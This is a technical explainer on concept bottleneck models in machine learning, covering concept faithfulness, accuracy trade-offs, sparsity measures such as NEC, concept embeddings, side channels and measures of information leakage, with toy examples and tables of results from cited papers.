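### Bottlenecks in language models

The same approach works for text in principle. To predict the rating of a restaurant review, one could have a language model propose concepts such as "slow service", automatically score every review on each concept, and train a sparse label predictor on the scores. Sun and colleagues' CB-LLM applies concept bottlenecks to language models, and Guide Labs trained its language model Steerling-8B with a concept layer.

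In a text classifier without a side channel, the contributions of the named concepts add up to the score, so a reader can see that "slow service" lowered the restaurant's score by a star. The concept values don't show how the model found slow service in the text. If the review says "we only waited an hour, how lovely", a reader can see whether the model detected the complaint, but not whether it recognised the sarcasm or only picked up on the word "hour".

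Generating text is harder to explain this way. The choice of the next word depends on grammar, spelling, facts and the preceding sentences, and a manageable list of named concepts is unlikely to cover all of this. A designer can add a side channel or a large number of unnamed concepts, but the named ones then explain only part of the choice. For example, if "polite" adds 0.5 to the score of the word "Lyon" and the unnamed part of the model adds 6, "polite" explains almost nothing about why the model wrote "Lyon" rather than "Paris". Raising "polite" may well still change the tone of the answer, which is useful.

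How much the layer explains therefore depends on how much of each word's score comes from named concepts. Even if that share is high, the layer explains only one word at a time. An error in a long argument may result from a plan the model formed many words earlier, and a list of concepts for each word may not reveal that plan.

### When a score doesn't mean what its name says

Automatic labelling creates a risk that hand-made labels mostly avoid, which is that the value called "black wings" may measure something else. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, call a concept layer $\pi_\theta$ faithful if its parameters $\theta$ minimise

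$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,c)\sim P_{\text{task}}}\big[L(\pi_\theta(a(x)),\, c)\big]$$

Here $a(x)$ is the list of activations for the input $x$, $c$ contains the true concept values, $L$ measures the error, and the average is over the inputs of the actual task. This sense of "faithful" differs from the earlier one because it concerns only whether the concept values are right, not whether they explain the prediction. The error also only has to be as small as the layer allows, so if the network barely encodes wing colour, the best possible reading may be poor and still count as faithful.

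Task accuracy is a poor measure of this, because even meaningless concepts can preserve the information in the activations. In the toy layer with two neurons, we could choose the directions $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$ at random. A photograph with activations $(3, 4)$ then has readings of 4.8 and −1.4. If the blackbird score is $2a_1 - a_2$, the network gives this photograph a score of 2. A label predictor that gives the readings weights of 1 and 2 gets the same score, since $4.8 - 2 \cdot 1.4 = 2$, and it would match the network's score for every photograph. We could call the two directions "black wings" and "hooked bill" without changing the accuracy.

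Real layers have hundreds of neurons, but their activations often vary in far fewer dimensions, so a moderate number of random directions can be enough to capture that variation. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that trained concept layers were only slightly more accurate on the task than random ones of the same size.

They identify two ways in which a concept layer can go wrong. One is a shift between the pictures used to learn the concepts and those of the task. Stripes on fabric may produce different activations from stripes on a bird, even though the word means the same thing. Schmalwasser and colleagues adapt a bound from the theory of transferring models between data sets:

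$$J_{\text{task}} \le J_{\text{aux}} + \tfrac{1}{2}d + \Omega + \lambda$$

The concept error on the task, $J_{\text{task}}$, is at most $J_{\text{aux}} + d/2 + \Omega + \lambda$. Here $J_{\text{aux}}$ is the error on the auxiliary pictures, $d$ is the distance between the auxiliary and task sets, $\Omega$ accounts for the limited sample size, and $\lambda$ is the combined error of the best single layer for both sets. To estimate $d$, one trains a classifier to tell the activations of the two sets apart and computes $2(1-2\epsilon)$ from its error rate $\epsilon$. An error rate of 50% means the sets look alike to the classifier and gives a $d$ of 0, while an error rate of 5% gives 1.8.

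This estimate needs no concept labels for the task. On the synthetic Elements pictures, its correlation with the actual loss in concept accuracy was above 0.9. On CUB and Broden it was above 0.85, though a comparison between two data sets is limited evidence. A large distance is best treated as a warning, since two sets can also differ in ways that don't affect the concept.

The other source of trouble is systematic labelling errors. If $\delta(x)$ is the automatic label minus the true one, the errors don't change the best concept layer as long as

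$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(x)\, a_j(x)\big] = 0$$

for every neuron $j$. A labeller that reports a boat whenever it detects water violates this condition, because its errors occur exactly where the neurons for water are active. The layer then learns to detect water and call it "boat".

Random errors do much less harm. They don't quite satisfy the condition, because randomly flipping 25% of yes-or-no labels moves the ideal score from 1 to 0.75 where the concept is present and from 0 to 0.25 where it is absent. But both scores stay on the correct side of 0.5.

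Schmalwasser and colleagues tested both problems on Elements, where they know every object's true colour, shape and texture. They compared the trained label predictor with one that follows the correct rule for turning true concepts into classes. With 36 classes, guessing would be right about 3% of the time.

| How the concept layer learned | Concept accuracy on the task | Task accuracy, trained label predictor | Task accuracy, correct rule |
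|---|---|---|---|
| Task pictures, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Very different pictures, true labels | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task pictures, 25% of labels flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task pictures, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task pictures, labels from the image model DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Task pictures, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained label predictor learns to use whatever the concept values contain, so its accuracy reveals none of the failures and makes all six models look equally good. Labelling plain geometric shapes was a hard test for the automatic labellers, which learned from natural images. They would probably do better on ordinary photographs, but their errors on CUB were also systematic.

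The last row also shows that average concept accuracy can be misleading. Grounding DINO often missed concepts that were present, which hardly lowers accuracy when most concepts are absent. Schmalwasser and colleagues prefer it by another criterion, because its errors had the lowest average correlation with the activations (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3). But it scored 4% under the correct rule, so the correlation is not enough to choose a labeller.

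Wrong concept values and leakage are separate problems. The model in the first row had perfect concept accuracy, but its leakage measure was still well above zero because the trained label predictor used extra information in the exact values. A value of 0.94 instead of 0.91 for "red" might, for example, reveal something about the shape. Now suppose a "black wings" score actually detects water, and is rounded to 0 or 1 before going into a fixed rule from a field guide. The rule can't use hidden information, but its input is wrong. Schmalwasser and colleagues illustrate this case with the correct rule, for which the leakage measure is zero by definition, so it is a logical point rather than an experimental finding.

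### Checking names against a small hand-labelled sample

Automatic labelling still needs human labels to check the concept names, but a small sample is enough. The sample should come from the task's own data, since a name that fits in Broden may not fit on CUB. The person labelling shouldn't see the model's concept values and should be allowed to answer "can't tell".

Checking a model's labels for a rare concept requires a sample with enough positive cases. Suppose a model reports black wings in 1,000 of 10,000 photographs. A birder checks 50 of these and finds black wings in 40, then checks 50 of the other 9,000 and finds black wings in 5. The model's positive answers are right about 80% of the time. But the other photographs contain about 900 birds with black wings, so the model finds only about 800 of 1,700, or 47%. The birder agreed with the model on 85 of the 100 photographs she checked,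 but that figure alone would not have shown how many black-winged birds the model misses.

With 50 photographs, the 80% figure has a margin of error of about 11 points, and the estimate of 900 missed birds is much rougher. A sample of this size is enough to detect a badly wrong name, but not to rank two good labellers. Checking all 278 concepts of the mechanistic CBM for CUB this way would take 27,800 labels, while labelling every photograph would take about 3.3 million. The concepts with the largest weights are a sensible place to start.

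As with mined directions, the sample should include unusual photographs that separate a concept from the features it usually appears with, such as black-winged birds away from water. Where experts know how the concepts determine the class, they can replace the trained label predictor with their own rule, as in the Elements experiment. A sharp fall in accuracy would suggest that the values don't represent the concepts they are named after, or that the rule is incomplete. Checking individual concepts by hand can show which explanation is right.

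## Measuring and reducing the loss of accuracy

A concept bottleneck model can be less accurate than an ordinary network for several reasons. Its concepts may leave out something the label depends on, which researchers call incompleteness. For example, two species may share all the concepts the model uses. The encoder may also predict the concepts wrongly, or the label predictor may be too simple to combine correct concepts into the right label. These causes need different remedies, so it makes sense to find out which one is responsible before changing the model.

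### Finding the cause of the loss

Incompleteness puts a ceiling on accuracy. If a combination of concepts $c$ and a label $y$ occur together with probability $P(c, y)$, the best possible label predictor gives the most common label for each combination and reaches an accuracy of

$$\sum_c \max_y P(c, y)$$

Suppose 50% of photographs show species A, 30% show species B, and 20% show a third species with the same black wings and hooked bill as A. The best predictor outputs "A" for both A and the third species, so its accuracy is at most 80%. A small number of concepts also limits how many classes a model can distinguish. In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) tested models on photographs of celebrities with 256 classes and six yes-or-no concepts. These concepts have 64 combinations, so a hard bottleneck could predict at most 64 of the classes.

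A label predictor can also fail when the concepts are complete. If the label is "yes" only when exactly one of two concepts, $c_1$ and $c_2$, is present, a linear predictor gets at most three of the four combinations right. Adding the product $c_1c_2$ as an input solves this, because $c_1 + c_2 - 2c_1c_2$ is 1 when exactly one concept is present and 0 otherwise.

Knab and colleagues count it among the main advantages of CBMs that one can trace a mistake either to a wrong concept value or to faulty reasoning from correct ones. The same idea works for the accuracy of a whole model, if the test data have true concept labels. The figures here are invented:

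| Model | Accuracy | Main cause of the drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | 90% | – |
| Flexible predictor, trained and tested on true concepts | 84% | Incompleteness |
| The CBM's simple label predictor, trained and tested on true concepts | 80% | Label predictor too simple |
| Full CBM | 73% | Wrong concept values |

In this case, better concept predictions could recover up to 7 points and a better label predictor up to 4. The remaining 6 would require new concepts.

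Correcting concepts, as Shin and colleagues did, allows a similar diagnosis on real data. On CUB, where all birds of a species have the same concept labels, correcting every concept removed all the error, so the loss came from wrong concept values. On SkinCon, much of the error remained, so the concepts were incomplete, the label predictor combined them badly, or both.

The differences are only approximate. True concept values can contain information that no network could read from the photograph, which makes incompleteness look smaller than it is. Leakage can hide the effect of wrong concept values, because a model that uses soft values may be more accurate with them than with the true ones.

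### Comparing models at the same number of concepts

Adding concepts usually raises a CBM's accuracy, even if the concepts are meaningless. In the toy layer with two neurons, two random directions were enough to reproduce the network's score. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, prove a general version of this. Take any score that is a weighted sum of $d$ activations plus a constant, with weights $w$, and let a linear label predictor imitate it from $k$ random directions. The average squared error of the best imitation is

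$$E(k) \le \begin{cases} \lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \dfrac{k}{d}\right)\|w\|^2 & \text{if } k < d \\ 0 & \text{if } k \ge d \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the variance of the activations in the direction in which they vary most. For a layer with 512 neurons, 512 random "concepts" reproduce the score exactly, and 256 already halve the limit on the error.

The theorem concerns random weights, but it helps explain why bottlenecks built from random words can be about as accurate as those built from sensible concepts, as Yan and colleagues found in 2023. According to *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, this can happen once the number of concepts reaches about half the number of neurons, because the label predictor can then largely reconstruct the activations. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the concepts mean what their names suggest.

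Srivastava and colleagues propose comparing models at the same number of effective concepts (NEC), which is the average number of non-zero weights per class. For $C$ classes, $k$ concepts and label-predictor weights $W_{ij}$,

$$\text{NEC} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\{W_{ij} \ne 0\}$$

The toy label predictor with $3 \cdot \text{wings} + 1 \cdot \text{bill}$ for species A and $2 \cdot \text{bill}$ for species B has three non-zero weights for two classes, so its NEC is 1.5. They recommend an NEC of 5, which is low enough for a user to check every concept behind a decision. They start with a penalty so strong that very few weights differ from zero, and weaken it step by step until the NEC is close to 5. They then set the smallest weights to zero to bring it to exactly 5.

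If one instead trains a model with many concepts and shows the user only the top five, those five may not explain the decision. When Srivastava and colleagues removed all but the five largest weights per class on CUB, 49% of the label-free CBM's predictions changed. For LaBo and LM4CV, two other bottlenecks with concepts from language models, the figures were 81% and 98%.

They also trained label predictors on concept layers with random, untrained weights. These are the accuracies at an NEC of 5:

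| Data set and backbone | Random weights | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |
| CUB, CLIP's ResNet-50 | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
| ImageNet, CLIP's ResNet-50 | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |

The backbone is the network that supplies the activations. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that a low NEC controls leakage, because random layers do much worse at a low NEC than with many concepts. This holds for three of the four rows. On CUB with a ResNet-18, random weights beat the label-free CBM by 15 points, even with only five concepts per class. This is probably because the backbone had already learned to separate the 200 species, so a few arbitrary directions are enough to tell most of them apart. Anyone who reports results on CUB with such a backbone should include the random baseline, since 70% accuracy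 would otherwise look impressive.

NEC also can't detect leakage that enters through the labels, which is why random phrases worked so well in VLG-CBM. The last column of the table therefore probably overstates how useful the named concepts are. A convincing comparison needs a control with random weights, to test whether training the concept layer helped, and one with random words, to test whether the names helped, both at the same NEC.

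A limit on NEC can be too strict when there are few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts in the whole model, but a varied class may need different concepts for different pictures. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* therefore introduces the number of contributing concepts (NCC). For each picture and class, the paper multiplies every concept value by its weight, takes absolute values, and counts the fewest contributions that add up to at least 95% of the total. NCC is the average of these counts.

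When the mechanistic CBM was limited to an NCC of five instead of an NEC of five, the number of concepts it used on the skin photographs of ISIC2018 rose from 29 to 47, and its accuracy rose from 69.4% to 72.8%. On CUB, accuracy rose by only about 1 point. NCC is fairer to data sets with few classes, but it makes the model as a whole harder to understand, because up to 5% of each score can come from concepts the user never sees.

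### How large the gaps are

The table compares black boxes with two recent kinds of bottleneck and an older one. The figures for the mechanistic CBM come from *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), at an NEC of 5. The other figures come from De Santis and colleagues (2025), who introduced the learnable concept-based model (LCBM), which finds its own concepts. They set the total number of concepts but did not limit NEC.

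| Model | Data set | Backbone | Concepts | Black box | Bottleneck | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic CBM | CUB | ResNet-18 | 278 | 76.7% | 72.5% | 4.1 |
| Mechanistic CBM | ISIC2018 | ResNet-50 | 73 | 79.4% | 69.4% | 10.0 |
| Mechanistic CBM | ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 2,648 | 76.2% | 71.2% | 4.9 |
| LCBM | CUB | ResNet-18 | 112 | 68.0% | 60.5% | 7.4 |
| LCBM | CUB | ViT-B/32 | 112 | 78.7% | 78.1% | 0.6 |
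| LCBM | CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 20 | 59.5% | 57.9% | 1.6 |
| LCBM | Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 30 | 57.6% | 57.8% | −0.2 |
| LCBM | Tiny ImageNet | ViT-B/32 | 30 | 73.0% | 71.9% | 1.1 |
| Label-free CBM | CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 20 | 59.5% | 38.8% | 20.8 |
| Label-free CBM | CUB | ViT-B/32 | 112 | 78.7% | 77.1% | 1.6 |

De Santis and colleagues write that LCBM's loss of accuracy is always below 1–2%. Their own result for CUB with a ResNet-18 contradicts this, but most of the other gaps are that small. These small gaps don't show that LCBM is better than the mechanistic CBM, because LCBM passes on much more information per concept, as explained below. The black boxes also differ. The two papers report accuracies of 76.7% and 68.0% for a ResNet-18 on CUB, so a gap is meaningful only relative to the baseline in the same row.

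For the mechanistic CBM, one can estimate part of the accuracy loss without true concept labels. With the SAE's reconstruction in place of the original activations, the network kept about 98% of its accuracy on CUB (a loss of roughly 1 point) and 97% on ImageNet (roughly 2.6 points). The rest of the loss presumably arises later, when GPT-4.1's labels replace the SAE's strengths and the label predictor is limited to five concepts per class.

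A model's lead over the random baseline is at least as informative as its gap to the black box. At an NEC of 5 on CUB, the mechanistic CBM reaches 72.5% accuracy, less than 4 points above the 68.9% for random weights. On ImageNet the lead is about 30 points. Both comparisons are rough because they combine results from different papers, but the ImageNet lead is much better evidence that the concept layer learned something useful.

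### Adding concepts

A designer can remedy incompleteness by adding the missing concepts. To find them, the designer can look for pairs of classes that the model confuses even when given the true concept values, and ask an expert what distinguishes them. In the toy example, adding one concept that separates species A from the third species would raise the maximum accuracy from 80% to 100%. The model stays as readable as before, as long as the label predictor remains sparse.

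This requires somebody to know the missing concept and label it. Adding hundreds of automatically proposed concepts is easier, but by the theorem above, accuracy then rises whether or not the concepts are good. With more concepts, the encoder can also make more mistakes. It is useful to check whether a new concept improves accuracy when the label predictor receives the concept's true value, and whether it improves accuracy at the same NEC.

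### Concept embeddings

A concept embedding model (CEM) keeps the named concepts but represents each one with a list of numbers, called an embedding, instead of a single number. For concept $i$, the model computes two embeddings from the input, $\hat{c}_i^+$ for "present" and $\hat{c}_i^-$ for "absent". It uses both to estimate the probability $\hat{p}_i$ that the concept is present, and then mixes them:

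$$\hat{c}_i = \hat{p}_i\,\hat{c}_i^+ + (1-\hat{p}_i)\,\hat{c}_i^-$$

The label predictor receives the mixed embeddings of all $k$ concepts. Each embedding has $m$ numbers, so the predictor's input has $km$ numbers instead of $k$.

Suppose that for one photograph, the two embeddings for "black wings" are $(2, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, and the model gives the concept a probability of 0.2. The mixture is $0.2 \cdot (2, 1) + 0.8 \cdot (0, -1) = (0.4, -0.6)$. If a birder sees that the wings are black and sets the probability to 1, the label predictor receives $(2, 1)$.

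To prepare the model for such corrections, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues intervene at random during training, a method they call RandInt. Each time the model processes an example, each predicted probability has a 0.25 chance of being replaced by the true value. If the wings are black and their probability is replaced, the label predictor receives only $\hat{c}_i^+$, so the task loss changes that embedding but not $\hat{c}_i^-$. CEMs trained with RandInt responded much better to corrections than those trained without it. RandInt did not have this benefit for the other bottlenecks they tested.

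CEMs recovered the lost accuracy and did much better than ordinary CBMs, both when the label was not a linear function of the concepts and when the concepts were incomplete. Their lead reached 45 points on one synthetic data set. On the celebrity photographs, they were about 5 points more accurate than a network trained without concepts. All the concept models predicted the concepts about equally well, so the gain came from the extra information in the embeddings.

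That extra information is also the main drawback. The embeddings depend on the photograph, so another bird with black wings might have $(2, 3)$ where the first has $(2, 1)$. Both birds then have the same corrected concept value, but the label predictor can still distinguish them. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that the embeddings for "white wings" lay close together for birds of the same species. They present this as a richer representation of the concept, but it also means that the concept probabilities alone don't determine the prediction, so a user who reads only those may miss the real reason for it.

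In another experiment, they trained models on 28 of CUB's 112 concepts and then used a linear classifier to predict the other 84 from the bottleneck. The classifier was right 94.3% of the time with a CEM and 91.8% with a hybrid model of the same size. They conclude that the CEM's bottleneck is more interpretable, but, as with the earlier experiment, there is a second reading: the result equally shows that embeddings named after 28 concepts contain a good deal of information about others.

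CEMs also tolerated a few wrong corrections better than ordinary CBMs, which is useful if experts make mistakes. The researchers suggest that even the wrong embedding still contains information about the task. This can also make a model ignore valid corrections, which may contribute to the problem with noisy photographs described earlier.

### Hybrid models and residual side channels

A hybrid CBM adds unlabelled units alongside the named concepts and passes both to the label predictor. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that hybrid models matched the accuracy of black boxes, but that correcting their concepts had little effect. This is probably because joint training lets the unlabelled units learn the class directly, so the label predictor relies little on the named concepts.

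In a residual model, the side channel adds its own score to the one from the concepts:

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x)) + r(a(x))$$

Here $a(x)$ are the network's activations and $r$ is a second predictor. Because the post-hoc CBM trains and freezes its concept part before training $r$, $r$ mainly learns what the concepts missed. If both parts are trained together, $r$ can end up making predictions that the concept part could have made.

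A second argument for side channels is that they may reduce leakage. Sinha and Zhang describe work by Sawada and Nakamura, who suggest that leakage arises because a small bottleneck forces concept values to carry information that has no other path to the label predictor. A side channel provides that path, so the named concepts could stay closer to their meaning. This is plausible, but it helps little if the label predictor doesn't use the concepts.

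*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) measures how much a model relies on its side channel by comparing its predictions with and without it. The paper calls this measure the Sidechannel Independence Score and also uses it in training to penalize reliance on the side channel. This lets the designer choose a point between an ordinary concept bottleneck model and a black box, but it doesn't remove the trade-off. If two species share every named concept, a model can tell them apart only by using the side channel, so a strong enough penalty will make it confuse them again.

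A report on a model with a side channel should at least give the model's accuracy with the channel switched off. If switching it off lowers accuracy from 85% to 60%, the named concepts can't fully explain the model's predictions.

### Extra concepts without labels

Unlabelled units are more useful if people can recognise what they stand for. LCBM learns all its concepts without labels and tries to make them recognisable. Training rewards concepts that help to rebuild the image and predict the class, and keeps each concept active in only a certain share of the images, such as 20%. This limit applies to the average over a batch, so a concept can be clearly present in one image and clearly absent in another.

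Each concept has an on-or-off value $\hat{c}_j$ and an embedding of 128 numbers. The score for class $i$ is

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_j w_{ij}(x)\,\hat{c}_j$$

Unlike an ordinary linear label predictor, this one computes its weights $w_{ij}(x)$ from the embeddings, so they change from image to image. "Dark wings" might add 3 to the blackbird score in one photograph and subtract 1 in another. A user can see how much each concept contributed to a given prediction, but can't learn one set of weights and apply it to the next photograph. This flexibility helps explain LCBM's small losses of accuracy. With 20 concepts, the embeddings contain 2,560 numbers, five times as many as the 512 activations of a ResNet-18's last layer.

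The concepts still need names, and they match human ones only loosely. De Santis and colleagues paired them with CUB's attributes as closely as possible and measured an F1 score of 0.55, compared with 0.45 for the label-free CBM. When they changed concept values at random, accuracy fell sharply on five of the seven data sets. The predictions there evidently depend on the values, but this doesn't show that a person could improve the predictions by correcting the values, because nobody knows the correct value of an unnamed concept.

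### Whether the trade-off is unavoidable

Knab and colleagues regard the tension between accuracy and interpretability as fundamental. If the concepts don't contain everything the task requires, accuracy must fall, and adding concepts or using a more complex label predictor makes the model harder to understand. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues disagree, and present the CEM as the first concept-based model that doesn't have to compromise between accuracy and interpretability.

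Part of the disagreement is about whether one means ideal or real models. A CBM computes its concepts from the input, so they can't contain information about the label that the input lacks. An ideal predictor given only the concepts therefore can't be more accurate than one given the input, though it can be equally accurate if the concepts are complete. Real networks are far from ideal, and concept labels help in training them. On Koh and colleagues' knee X-rays, where radiologists use the concepts to assign the grade, the CBMs did slightly better than the standard network, so using a CBM may not reduce accuracy in such cases.

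The two sides also measure interpretability differently. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues use a concept alignment score, which groups images by their embeddings for a concept and checks whether the images in each group have the same true label for that concept. This test is weak on CUB, where all birds of a species share the same concept labels. If the embedding for "black wings" encoded only the species, then with enough groups, each group would contain a single species and its labels would match perfectly, even though the embedding contained far more than wing colour.

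In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, every method was more accurate when it could use more concepts per decision. On ISIC2018, the mechanistic CBM was 10.0 points less accurate than the black box at an NEC of 5, but only 5.9 points less accurate on average over limits from 5 to 30. Much of the loss at an NEC of 5 therefore came from keeping the explanation short, and whether that loss is acceptable depends on whether anyone will read the explanation.

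A trade-off between accuracy and understanding seems unavoidable when the list of concepts is fixed and incomplete and the label predictor is simple. It is not unavoidable in general, because better concepts can improve both. But most models reported to avoid the trade-off do so by letting information beyond the named concepts reach the label predictor, and their accuracy alone can't show how much the predictions still depend on those concepts.

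## Checking whether predictions depend only on the named concepts

A concept bottleneck model can predict the right label using information that its named concepts don't express. Suppose a model classifies photographs of two equally common species, both striped, and its only concept is "striped". With true concept values, its accuracy could be at most 50%, because every photograph would have the same value. But suppose the encoder outputs 0.95 for species A and 0.75 for species B. Both values count as "striped", so every concept prediction is correct, and a label predictor with a threshold of 0.85 also identifies every species correctly. A user who asks why the model chose A sees only "striped", which is equally true of B.

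This is the simplest form of leakage. If a birder confirms the stripes by setting the value to 1, the model predicts A for every photograph and its accuracy falls to 50%. Her correction is accurate but overwrites the extra information the label predictor needs.

Leakage can occur even when nothing is wrong with the training. Species B may have fainter stripes, so that 0.75 reflects real uncertainty. Joint training can then widen the difference, because any value that separates the species lowers the task loss.

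*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) recounts how two groups described the problem in 2021. Margeloiu and colleagues used heat maps of concept encoders to show that an encoder can predict a concept accurately without relying only on that concept's features. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that soft concept values let the label predictor use information about other concepts or the label.

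### Measuring the extra information

Most measures of leakage use mutual information, which is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(A;B) = H(B) - H(B \mid A)$$

The entropy $H(B)$ is the uncertainty about $B$, and $H(B \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $A$ is known. The uncertainty about which of two equally likely species a photograph shows is 1 bit. In the example, the true concept gives 0 bits about the species and the predicted value gives 1 bit. If one photograph in ten of each species fell on the wrong side of the cut, knowing the side would still give 0.53 bits.

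Let $C_i$ be the true value of concept $i$, $\hat{C}_i$ its predicted value and $Y$ the label. Task leakage means that the prediction contains more information about the label than the true concept does:

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

Inter-concept leakage is defined in the same way, with another concept $C_j$ in place of $Y$. For example, the encoder might give higher "striped" values to animals with long tails even though stripes and tail length are unrelated in the data. The comparison with the true concept is essential because concepts are supposed to contain some information about the label, as black wings help to identify a blackbird.

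Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turn these ideas into two scores, concepts-task leakage (CTL) and interconcept leakage (ICL):

$$T_i = I(\hat{C}_i; Y) - I(C_i; Y), \qquad \text{CTL}_i = \frac{\max(0,\ T_i)}{H(Y)}$$

$$U_{ij} = I(\hat{C}_i; \hat{C}_j) - I(C_i; C_j), \qquad \text{ICL}_{ij} = \frac{\max(0,\ U_{ij})}{\sqrt{H(\hat{C}_i)\,H(\hat{C}_j)}}$$

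$T_i$ and $U_{ij}$ are the surplus information in the predicted values, and a negative surplus counts as 0. The stripes have a CTL of 1, the highest possible. ICL differs slightly from the definition above because it compares predicted concepts with each other.

Parisini and colleagues report that both scores strongly predict how a model behaves under interventions, and do so better than earlier measures. This is good evidence for the scores, since leakage does its most visible damage during interventions. In concept embedding models, which pass on a list of numbers per concept by design, they found that these numbers leak information about other concepts as well as about the label. The causes they identify include too little weight on the concepts in training, an incomplete set of concepts, and a label predictor of the wrong form. If the predictor can't express how the label depends on a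 concept, joint training can compensate by changing the concept values.

A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, partly because gains and losses can cancel out. If a true concept provides 0.5 bits about the species, an inaccurate prediction of it might keep 0.3 bits and add 0.2 bits of leaked information, giving a CTL of 0.

The scores also use at most two concept values at a time. Suppose all animals are striped and long-tailed, and the encoder gives each concept either 0.95 or 0.75. The two values always match for species A and always differ for species B, and all four combinations are equally common. Neither value alone helps predict the species or the other value, so every CTL and ICL score is 0, even though the two values together identify the species perfectly.

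Small leaks can also add up. Identifying one of 15 equally common species takes about 3.9 bits, so a CTL of 0.026 corresponds to only 0.1 bits. But 39 concepts that each leaked a different 0.1 bits would together identify the species completely. Real leaks overlap, so it would take more concepts. Still, an average score close to zero doesn't guarantee that the concepts together leak little.

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) also uses information theory to measure leakage. *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin, 2025) instead proposes a score called Irrelevant Concept Contribution. The paper reports that models can reach state-of-the-art accuracy on common data sets using only relevant concepts that count in favour of the predicted class. If this holds up, leakage is less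 necessary for high accuracy on those data sets than the performance of leaky models suggests.

### Accuracy that the true concepts can't explain

A simpler measure needs no estimate of mutual information. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as the accuracy a model gains over the best possible predictor that uses true concepts:

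$$\Lambda = \max(\text{ACC}_f - \text{ACC}_{\text{optimal}},\ 0)$$

$\text{ACC}_f$ is the accuracy of the model $f$ with its predicted concepts. In the stripes example, $\Lambda$ is 50 points. In practice, a linear classifier trained on the true concepts is used in place of the best predictor, which can overestimate the surplus if a linear classifier can't capture how the label depends on the concepts.

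They tested this on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures in ten classes, with eight broad concepts such as "clothes" and "tops". T-shirts, pullovers and shirts all count as "tops", so the true concepts can't separate them, and the linear classifier reached 60.0% accuracy. An ordinary jointly trained CBM reached 91.2%. As the researchers replaced more of its predicted concepts with true ones, its accuracy fell to about 60%. Both the surplus and the interventions therefore indicate that about 31 points of the CBM's accuracy came from information outside the concepts.

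The same measure cannot detect leakage on CUB. The labels that Koh and colleagues prepared give each species its own combination of concepts, so a classifier given the true concepts reaches 100% accuracy, which no model can exceed however much it leaks. The CBM in the same paper reached 73.8% on CUB, and its surplus is 0 by definition. A data set whose concepts are known to be incomplete is much better for detecting leakage.

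### A bottleneck that was never there

The usual training procedure does nothing to prevent leakage. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the concept loss encourages each value to encode its concept but doesn't penalise it for encoding other information. In the worst case, a concept's representation could encode the whole image and still satisfy the objective.

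They also argue that this leaves interventions badly defined, because if the value for "striped" also depends on the species, no single value means only "striped". The common workaround sets a concept to the 95th percentile of its values in training. In the stripes example, that is the value for species A, so marking the stripes as present also reveals the species to the label predictor.

Their remedy, the minimal CBM, adds a third term to the loss. This term penalises a concept value $Z_j$ that cannot be predicted from the true concept $C_j$ alone, which corresponds to minimising $I(Z_j; X \mid C_j)$, the information $Z_j$ contains about the input $X$ beyond $C_j$. For yes-or-no concepts, the target for each value is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and the penalty is proportional to the squared distance from the target.

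Suppose the stripes model works with logits. The probability 0.95 has a logit of 2.94 and 0.75 has a logit of 1.10, so the penalty, half the squared distance from 3, is 0.002 for species A and 1.81 for species B. Training therefore pushes B's value up towards A's. The model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every value, so even before the penalty has any effect, the best cut between 2.94 and 1.10 would identify the species correctly only about 82% of the time instead of always.

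The title overstates the case a little. A hard bottleneck passes on only a 0 or a 1 per concept, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that this imposes its own limit. But rounding doesn't remove every leak. If the encoder wrongly outputs "not striped" for 30% of species B and never for species A, every 0 identifies species B, and the label predictor can reach 65% accuracy when correct concept values should allow only 50%.

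Like any other method that removes leakage, the penalty can reduce accuracy. It competes with the task loss, and its weight determines how much extra information remains. If it removes all the extra information, the stripes model's accuracy falls back to 50%. The model's explanation is then faithful, and the low accuracy correctly shows that the concepts are insufficient.

### Concept values that come from the wrong place

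A value can contain nothing beyond its concept and still come from the wrong part of the picture. Suppose every black-winged bird in the data has a pointed beak and no other bird does. An encoder could set "black wings" to exactly 3 or −3 using only the beak. The minimal CBM's penalty and CTL would both be zero because the value matches the label perfectly.

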